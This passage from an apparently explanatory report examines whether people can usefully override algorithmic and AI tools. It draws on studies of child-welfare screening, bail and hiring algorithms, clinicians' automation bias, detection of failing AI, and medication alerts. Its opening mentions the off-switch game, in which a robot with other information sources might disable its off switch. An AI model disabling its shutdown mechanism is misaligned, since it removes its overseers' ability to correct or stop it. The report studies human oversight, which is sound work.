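The game is much simpler than a hospital. It covers one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. They also assume a fairly mild form of human error, in which the person makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake.

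### Child-welfare screeners who saw the wrong score

Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. A fault in the tool's database queries then turned some of its inputs into zeros, so workers saw wrong scores for some calls.

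*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done in 11,802 referrals. The workers compensated for many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and about 30% when it should not. When investigation should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate whether the displayed score was right or far too low.

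The workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all the calls it marked as mandatory. The rate for correctly marked calls must have been somewhat below 34%, so the workers could tell the two groups apart, but not very well.

These workers were in an unusually good position to notice errors. They heard the call themselves and could look up the family's correct records in the county's system, even when the tool was using zeros instead. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who start after a tool arrives may not have the same skills.

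The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, and a correct score could still be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. There is some evidence that the workers' corrections were good. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. Even so, the study is better evidence that people can catch a data fault than that they can improve on a tool that is working properly.

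### Bail judges and hiring managers who overruled a working tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who were overruling an algorithm that worked as intended. The algorithm recommended whether to release or detain people awaiting trial in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

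A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one, because defendants in jail can't miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could then estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

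The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the 62 judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence suggestive because the sample is so small.

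The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that case had no bearing on the risk these defendants posed.

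A court would struggle to identify the good judges and let only them override. Counting overrides wouldn't identify them, and Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable. The results also depend on evaluating bail decisions only by misconduct. That is the legal standard in this city, and the findings were similar for several definitions of misconduct, but a judge who cared about something else could look less skilled than they are.

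Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, but hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, for example, counted as an exception. The data included 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. The main measure of success was how long people stayed, because half of those who left did so within 99 days and the firms had paid to train them.

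Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7% less time. The test lengthened job tenure by roughly 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that people hired as exceptions were more productive while they stayed, although productivity data covered only about a quarter of the people hired.

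This evidence is weaker than the bail study because Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have made an exception. This is less likely when there are at least as many green applicants as people hired, and the results held when the researchers looked only at such cases. Managers might also have had good reasons for their exceptions, such as unusually weak green applicants. To check this, the researchers looked at people whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, which suggests that many exceptions were mistakes. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, and the estimate was noisy.

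Allegheny County probably differed from the other two settings because, in every affected case, the hotline workers could see correct records that the tool had read as zeros. Most of the judges and managers were relying on impressions when they overrode a tool that was working properly.

### Trials that compare people with and without an algorithm

Two newer experiments in child protection might seem to support override. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which some workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower than when workers decided alone. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster-care placements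 to the children at highest risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed.

These are encouraging results for giving people an algorithm and leaving the decision to them. But both trials compared people who had the algorithm with people who didn't, and neither tested the algorithm alone. The children might have done even better, or much worse, if nobody could depart from the score. To find out whether the right to override helps, an agency would need a third group of cases in which the algorithm's output always took effect, and few agencies would agree to that when children's safety is at stake.

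### Making overrides scarce

If people see too many cases as exceptions that justify an override, one remedy is to limit how many overrides they can make. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of decisions. The best strategy is to override only when the gain is at least the expected value of saving the override for later. Suppose the caseworker has one override left and two decisions to go, and saving it for the last decision would gain 5 on average. The caseworker should use it now only if it would gain at least 5. If most overrides bring small gains but a few prevent a disaster, the caseworker should save overrides for those few cases.

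Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers overrode more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and they shifted their overrides towards types of housing where places had recently opened. The calendar pattern could simply reflect staffing and when people arrive. The analysis doesn't measure whether the overrides helped anyone, so the case for a budget remains theoretical.

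A fixed budget of overrides would be dangerous on a hospital ward. If the laboratory feed broke overnight, the doctors could use up the week's overrides by mid-morning while the model went on making errors. They would need a way to downgrade the model or switch it off that didn't count against the budget. Allegheny County's rule is a gentler way to discourage needless overrides, because it requires a supervisor's approval but doesn't limit how many wrong scores a worker can reject.

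## Whether people notice that the AI is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, as when the ward's model flags a healthy man and the doctor orders a review he doesn't need. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when nobody reviews the woman the model left off the list.

Most experiments test errors of commission, probably because it is easy to plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it. In these experiments, doctors caught from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the errors, depending on the task.

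### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, that fell to about 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

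*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs with important limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

A later trial tested whether training protects doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses,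 the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the effect, because half of the recommendations in the first group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the first group must have scored about 62% on the other three cases, 23 points below the second group. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

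Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show that the course was useless. The comparison group had correct advice for every case, so the trial also can't show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes without AI. The 23-point difference therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to separating the two. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen because they were difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in 120 of them the doctor couldn't see its suggestions.

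When doctors could see the AI's wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The gap may reflect over-reliance on the AI, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Even without seeing the suggestion, doctors often made the same mistake as the AI, presumably because the case misled both in the same way. A human check is less useful if the person tends to make the same mistakes as the AI.

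The hidden suggestions also show a problem with how some researchers count automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in breast imaging, counts a response as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By that rule, the Spanish doctors would have shown automation bias in 40% of the cases where they did not see the AI's suggestion.

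Overall, doctors who could see the assistant included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for those who could not. The gain came from the harder cases, and on the easiest quarter the doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant than without it, although this was an exploratory result. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, so an independent repeat would be useful.

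People sometimes sense that advice is poor but accept it anyway. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, a series of 21 written cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. But they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (a catch rate of 50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (a needless override rate of 16%). They made these errors even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right, and lost points for a bad decision.

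At these rates, the formula for the gain from override gives a break-even point of about 75%, almost the same as for the intensive care doctors. The nurses and physicians caught fewer errors but also rejected fewer good recommendations. The true catch rate may be slightly below 50%, because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections. They also relied on participants to report their own profession, and most nurses don't normally accept or reject a diagnosis by themselves.

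### Which errors people miss

The same doctors can catch most AI errors of one kind and miss most of another. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department, where an AI drafted the discharge summaries for 58 of the 117 children in the final analysis. Doctors reviewed each draft before signing it. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the AI had added without any support in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

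The difference makes sense because a doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot, because it replaces something the doctor did write with a plausible medical phrase. For example, "PE" can stand for "physical examination" or "pulmonary embolism", and a doctor who skims the draft may read the one they meant even if the draft says the other.

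The missed errors may not have mattered much in this trial, since the reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as seriously consequential. But the doctors missed these errors despite a review that looked careful, in which they changed 48 of the 58 drafts. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's original drafts with the signed versions to find out which errors remain.

Human review can work very well when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions can be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

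Errors are even harder to notice when an AI summarises a patient's past records. A doctor can check a note of today's consultation against their own memory, but often reads a summary because there's no time to read the records. If the summary leaves out an old allergy, nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem with such summaries, and that it is harder to detect than invented information. The paper suggests giving doctors easy access to the source notes so they can check the summary.

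The ward's review list has the same weakness, because when a name is missing, the doctor has no false statement to correct. Fewer experiments have studied errors like this, though Sánchez reports that readers of medical images also became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer.

### When a good AI starts to fail

The discussion so far has been about whether people can catch individual errors. A mode switch depends on somebody noticing that the AI as a whole has got worse.

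*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, in four blocks of ten, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right for 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording, giving participants another clue that something was wrong.

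In the first block, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly, less than the 90% they would have got by always following the AI. Their needless override rate must therefore have been between about 10%, if nobody caught the AI's one error, and about 21%, if everybody did.

In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its answer. So they caught some of its errors, though turning the AI off would have been better.

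By the last block, participants were right only 58% of the time. There were two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and participants caught 58% of the AI's errors. Tossing a coin would have caught about half. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have got every answer right by choosing the opposite one.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

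Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves before they receive advice. In the last block, this group was right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected cognitive forcing to help.

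One possible explanation is that many participants took more frequent disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were making mistakes themselves. In the group that answered first, people became less confident in their initial answers during the experiment, even though those answers were not getting worse. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly.

Given what they had been told about the AI, this was not a foolish conclusion. Suppose a doctor can classify 75% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI gets 96% right. If the two make their mistakes independently, then whenever they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

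(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore defer to the AI in nearly every disagreement. If the AI's real accuracy has fallen to 50%, the same calculation gives only 25%, and the doctor should nearly always keep their own answer. The doctor can't tell from a single heart sound which policy is right. They need to know how accurate the AI is now, and the participants had only an old number.

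Their one useful clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. With the accuracies in this example, they should disagree about 27% of the time when the AI is working and 75% when it is always wrong. Yet only eight of the 24 people who had to commit to an answer first, and so could have seen every disagreement, reported a decline when asked.

The experiment has limits. Real AI systems rarely go from excellent to useless within 40 cases, and doctors don't normally diagnose from a heart sound alone. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people as well as warned them. But most real malfunctions are probably subtler than this one, and so harder to notice.

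### Learning from patients' outcomes

A doctor might also find out that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this by asking 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

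The AI's labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

Part of the reason may be that the labels affected the evidence the physicians saw. On average, they treated about 27 patients in the "highly sensitive" group and would have seen about 19 recover. In the other group, they treated about 17 and would have seen about 12 recover. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but a physician who remembered successes without working out rates would think the drug worked better for the first group.

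In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. To discover that the drug didn't work, they had to compare patients who took it with patients who didn't, but the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

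It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. They knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. It is more worrying that they still believed the labels after seeing 60 patients.

If doctors on a hospital ward review only the patients whom an AI model flags, they will find most of their emergencies among those patients, and the model will look better than it is. To learn how many sick patients the model misses, the hospital would have to review some unflagged patients too.

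### Why the intensive care doctors caught more errors

The 83% catch rate that Festor and colleagues measured in intensive care is much higher than most of these results, but several features of their experiment probably made the errors easier to catch.

The study's most important limitation is that the unsafe doses were extreme. In one scenario, the AI recommended sharply increasing a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues say their strict definition of "unsafe" may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop a bad recommendation.

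The doctors had also chosen their own doses before they saw the AI's. But answering first didn't help participants in the heart-sound experiment, so planning beforehand can't be the whole explanation. The difference may be that a dose is a number. A doctor who has planned a small dose and sees an AI recommend ten times as much knows immediately that the disagreement is serious, whereas a doctor who thinks a heart sound is normal and sees the word "abnormal" learns only that one of them is wrong.

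The intensive care doctors were under no time pressure, with about seven minutes for each patient. They knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, whereas the heart-sound participants had been promised 96% accuracy. For every patient, the researchers also asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, which nobody asks doctors in a real hospital running an AI in decision mode.

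Even in these favourable conditions, the AI influenced doctors who thought they were judging it independently. In 46% of trials, they changed their prescriptions after seeing its advice. On a scale from ignoring the advice to adopting it completely, how far they moved their doses did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. So a doctor can stop a dangerous dose and still prescribe something closer to it than they had planned.

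All these experiments also contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The AI was wrong in a third of the intensive care trials, half of the heart sounds and just over half of the cases that Choudhury and colleagues used. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a few dozen doctors. But people who see an error every few minutes are likely to stay more alert than people who see one a month, and a doctor may barely check an AI's answer after a long run of correct ones. If so, doctors will catch a smaller share of the AI's errors in ordinary use than they did in the experiments.

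### Is it automation bias or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that studies like these measure the effect of bad information, not of automation. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also make a mistake, and nobody would call that automation bias. To show that automation makes a difference, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person.

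The objection is a good one, because both groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues received advice from ChatGPT, so they differed in the quality of the information but not in its source. An earlier pair of experiments by Vinas and colleagues even partly supports the objection. Anonymous internet users did the same task as the physicians, but the classification was not described as the work of an AI. They made the same mistakes as the physicians, so a wrong label from an unspecified source seems to be enough to mislead people.

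The nurse in the intensive care simulation is the closest these studies come to a human adviser. An actor from the research team played the nurse and tried to talk doctors out of their decisions about unsafe recommendations. The nurse changed the decision in only about 5% of cases, though two junior doctors agreed to let an unsafe dose go ahead. This doesn't show that doctors resist people more than machines, because the nurse spoke after the doctors had made up their minds.

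The objection applies less well to errors of omission. An AI that fails to flag a patient hasn't given the doctor any false information. The harm happens because the doctor has stopped looking, which is much closer to what people usually mean by automation bias.

Doctors may accept wrong advice because a computer produced it, or because they would accept it from anyone. In either case override fails and the patient gets the wrong treatment, but the remedy depends on the reason. Teaching doctors about the failings of AI might help if they trust computers too much, but if they have trouble rejecting any plausible suggestion, they need a better way to check it.

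### What might help people notice

Telling doctors when to be suspicious of the AI is a promising approach. In a June 2026 trial with 72 physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested cues about the AI's accuracy together with a traffic-light signal, and the physicians who received them scored 7.6 points higher. The planted errors in the earlier trial had lowered physicians' scores by about 12 points, or 14 after statistical adjustment, so the cues and signal might recover half or more of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials tested different physicians. It is also hard to know how much the cues and the signal each contributed.

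A traffic light is useful only if it tends to turn red when the AI is wrong. If it shows green for a confident mistake, the doctor has one more reason to accept the mistake. An accuracy cue can also go out of date, as the promised 96% did in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that this figure led participants to trust the AI too much after it had begun to fail. A hospital that displays an accuracy figure therefore has to keep measuring it.

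Explanations have helped less than many people hoped. The intensive care AI offered four kinds of explanation, one of which showed the patient data that had most influenced its recommendation. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors and found that the doctors looked at the AI's screen more when a recommendation was unsafe. But they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses by comparing them with their own judgement. Festor and colleagues also cite earlier research on medical images in which explanations didn't help physicians identify biased models.

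Someone who changes their mind after seeing an AI's output may have noticed something they missed, rather than trusting the AI blindly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. An interface that shows doctors where to look could help them catch what they overlooked, whereas one that shows only a verdict may make them more confident without looking at the image again.

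Asking a colleague may help more than asking the software for an explanation. If the doctors who asked for a senior opinion count as having caught the error, the catch rate in intensive care rises from 83% to 92%, although the increase was not statistically significant. However, doctors also asked for a second opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, and a real hospital may not have a senior doctor free that often at night.

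The evidence on making people answer before they see the AI's answer is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance on AI, but it did not help in the heart-sound experiment. It also takes extra time, but it might still be worth using because it leaves a record of what doctors thought before the AI influenced them.

A hospital could use that record to detect when a model has started to fail. If the AI's accuracy drops from 96% to 50%, the doctor who is right about 75% of heart sounds should disagree with it about 50% of the time instead of 27%. A doctor who listens to four recordings a day would have trouble noticing that one disagreement had become two. A department that reads 100 a day would see disagreements rise from about 27 to about 50, and could switch the model to suggestion mode or off while someone investigated. Schlicker and colleagues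 similarly argue that hospitals and developers should monitor AI systems. If doctors record only their final answers, the warning will be weaker, because many of them will already have changed their minds to agree with the AI.

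## How clinicians use their right to override medication alerts

In experiments, doctors often accept wrong advice from an AI, but they tend to reject most medication alerts, including some they should have followed. Researchers have studied these overrides since at least 2000, making them the longest record of people using a right to override software. Nearly all of the alert software applies fixed rules rather than learning from data, so the record is limited evidence about newer AI.

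### How an alert fires and what an override records

A prescribing alert depends on a rule that compares a new prescription with the patient's record. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about kidney function at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. The software estimates how much blood a patient's kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, each minute. For a woman, the standard equation is

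clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine level)

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. An 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.2 gets a result of about 35 millilitres per minute. The threshold for metformin, a diabetes drug, is 50, so prescribing it for her triggers an alert. The threshold for hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, is 30, so prescribing that doesn't.

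The clinician then sees a changed dose or frequency, with a link to alternative drugs. To override the alert, they keep the original prescription and choose a reason from a menu, such as "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", or choose "other" and type their own.

The log records which alert fired, who overrode it and any reason they gave, but not whether they read the alert or whether the reason was true. In the sample Cho and colleagues checked, nobody who chose "other" as their reason typed an explanation. At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

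*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that, at a hospital in Medina, the most common reason for overriding an alert about two interacting drugs was "will monitor as recommended". A doctor who then does the monitoring has acted on the alert, even though the response is logged as an override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may also override an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram because of it.

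Other alerts don't require any response. In the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, the software checks each part of an order as the doctor enters it and shows any warning as a line of text beside the order. Researchers there have to infer an override from what the doctor ordered next. Yoo, Lee and colleagues did this for 102,887 alerts and concluded that doctors had overridden 63.8% of them (*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, 2020).

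### How often clinicians override, and how often reviewers agree with them

Override rates are high almost everywhere. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A later review of 44 studies, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians at the two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of all alerts, but inpatient prescribing there triggered 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

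Researchers read the patient's chart to find out whether an override was justified. Cho and colleagues first looked at how the patient's kidney function had changed over six months. Then they looked for evidence of the clinician's stated reason and checked whether the clinician had already tried a substitute drug. A researcher and a physician reviewed each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements.

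Clinicians had overridden 78.2% of the kidney alerts, and the reviewers judged 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. When clinicians wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug before, reviewers agreed with the override in about a third of cases. The sample covered 35 clinicians who had each received more than 20 of these alerts, so it may not represent clinicians who saw them less often. As with the bail judges, counting overrides would not have identified the people who made them badly, because 28.4% of overrides by the most frequent overriders in the sample were judged appropriate, compared with 31.6% for the others.

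Reviewers' judgements vary widely between types of alert. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the studies that Poly and colleagues list. Some ranges differ from those in their summary.

| What the alert is about | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergies | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drugs | 82–98% |
| Preferred or cheaper drugs | 57–83% |
| Doses | 44–89% |
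| Interactions between drugs | 0–84% |
| Drugs that may not suit older patients | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |

Reviewers probably judge allergy overrides appropriate so often because allergy records are often out of date, or because the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. The very wide ranges for interactions and kidney function are harder to interpret because the studies covered different patients and drugs, and each research team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same criteria in the same way. A hospital with stricter criteria could have judged the same overrides quite differently.

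Chart review also depends on what clinicians write down. If a doctor had a good reason for an override but didn't record it, reviewers may count the override as a mistake. If the alert happened to be irrelevant, they may also approve an override by a doctor who didn't read it. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm to patients, and Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased harmful drug effects in all five.

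### Good judgement or alert fatigue

Most overrides can be justified even when doctors ignore many clinically relevant alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, and the reviewers considered those overrides justified. But doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

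The doctors overrode about 96% of the irrelevant alerts and about 54% of the relevant ones. If an irrelevant alert counts as a wrong output, the first figure is their catch rate and the second is their needless override rate.

The 7.3% figure doesn't describe the department's alerts as a whole, because Park and colleagues left out interaction alerts and chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant. The needless override rate is based on only 28 cases. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant and even less on whether doctors had responded appropriately, perhaps because the doctors didn't have to give reasons.

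The chart review also found overrides that were not recorded as such in the log. Sometimes a doctor dropped an order after an alert, then placed the same order again within 48 hours. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of those were overridden. The 63.8% override rate that Yoo and colleagues estimated from the same department's earlier logs may therefore be too low.

A high override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are using good judgement or have *alert fatigue*, the habit of dismissing alerts unread after many irrelevant ones. In an invented example, a careful doctor reads every alert, overrides all the irrelevant ones and mistakenly overrides one relevant alert in ten. A tired doctor dismisses half of all alerts unread and treats the rest as the careful doctor would. A third doctor dismisses every alert. The table shows what each doctor does with 1,000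 alerts when 7% are relevant and when half are.

| Relevant alerts | Doctor | Override rate | Share of overrides that are appropriate | Relevant alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Careful | 94% | 99% | 7 |
| 7% | Tired | 97% | 96% | 39 |
| 7% | Dismisses everything | 100% | 93% | 70 |
| 50% | Careful | 55% | 91% | 50 |
| 50% | Tired | 78% | 65% | 275 |
| 50% | Dismisses everything | 100% | 50% | 500 |

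When few alerts are relevant, the careful and tired doctors have almost the same override rate, although the tired one dismisses more than five times as many relevant alerts. Chart reviewers would judge 93% of overrides appropriate even for the doctor who never reads an alert. A high share of appropriate overrides may therefore reflect how few alerts are relevant more than how well doctors judge them. To assess the doctors, a hospital has to count how many of the relevant alerts they dismissed.

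Irrelevant alerts also give doctors a reason to stop reading alerts. If each alert takes ten seconds to read and consider, a doctor spends more than two minutes per relevant alert when 7% are relevant, and 20 seconds when half are. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding habitual, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. This habit may explain why doctors in Seoul overrode the 15 relevant alerts, or they may have read the alerts and disagreed.

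Researchers seldom test which explanation is right. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. That review measured it by the number of alerts, which shows how much clinicians had to read but not whether they had stopped reading.

Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the cause of overrides, clinicians would override all types of alert at similar rates. If they override one type much more than another, they are probably telling the alerts apart, even if they do it badly. In the emergency department data that Yoo and colleagues analysed, doctors overrode 52% of allergy alerts and 65% of dose alerts. They also overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent. This suggests they weren't ignoring every alert, although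 the log used for this comparison probably missed many overrides.

A better measure would follow the same clinicians over time. Ray and colleagues propose that a hospital first record how often its clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, then treat a large and lasting fall from that level as a sign of fatigue.

### Making alerts harder to override

A hospital that wants doctors to follow more alerts can remove irrelevant ones or make alerts harder to dismiss. Some good evidence supports removing irrelevant alerts. When nine Dutch intensive care units limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that pose a high risk in intensive care, patients received about 12% fewer of those combinations. Four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so part of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones.

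Replacing a soft stop with a hard stop moves the software from suggesting towards deciding, because it then blocks the order unless the clinician changes the order or gets someone else to approve it.

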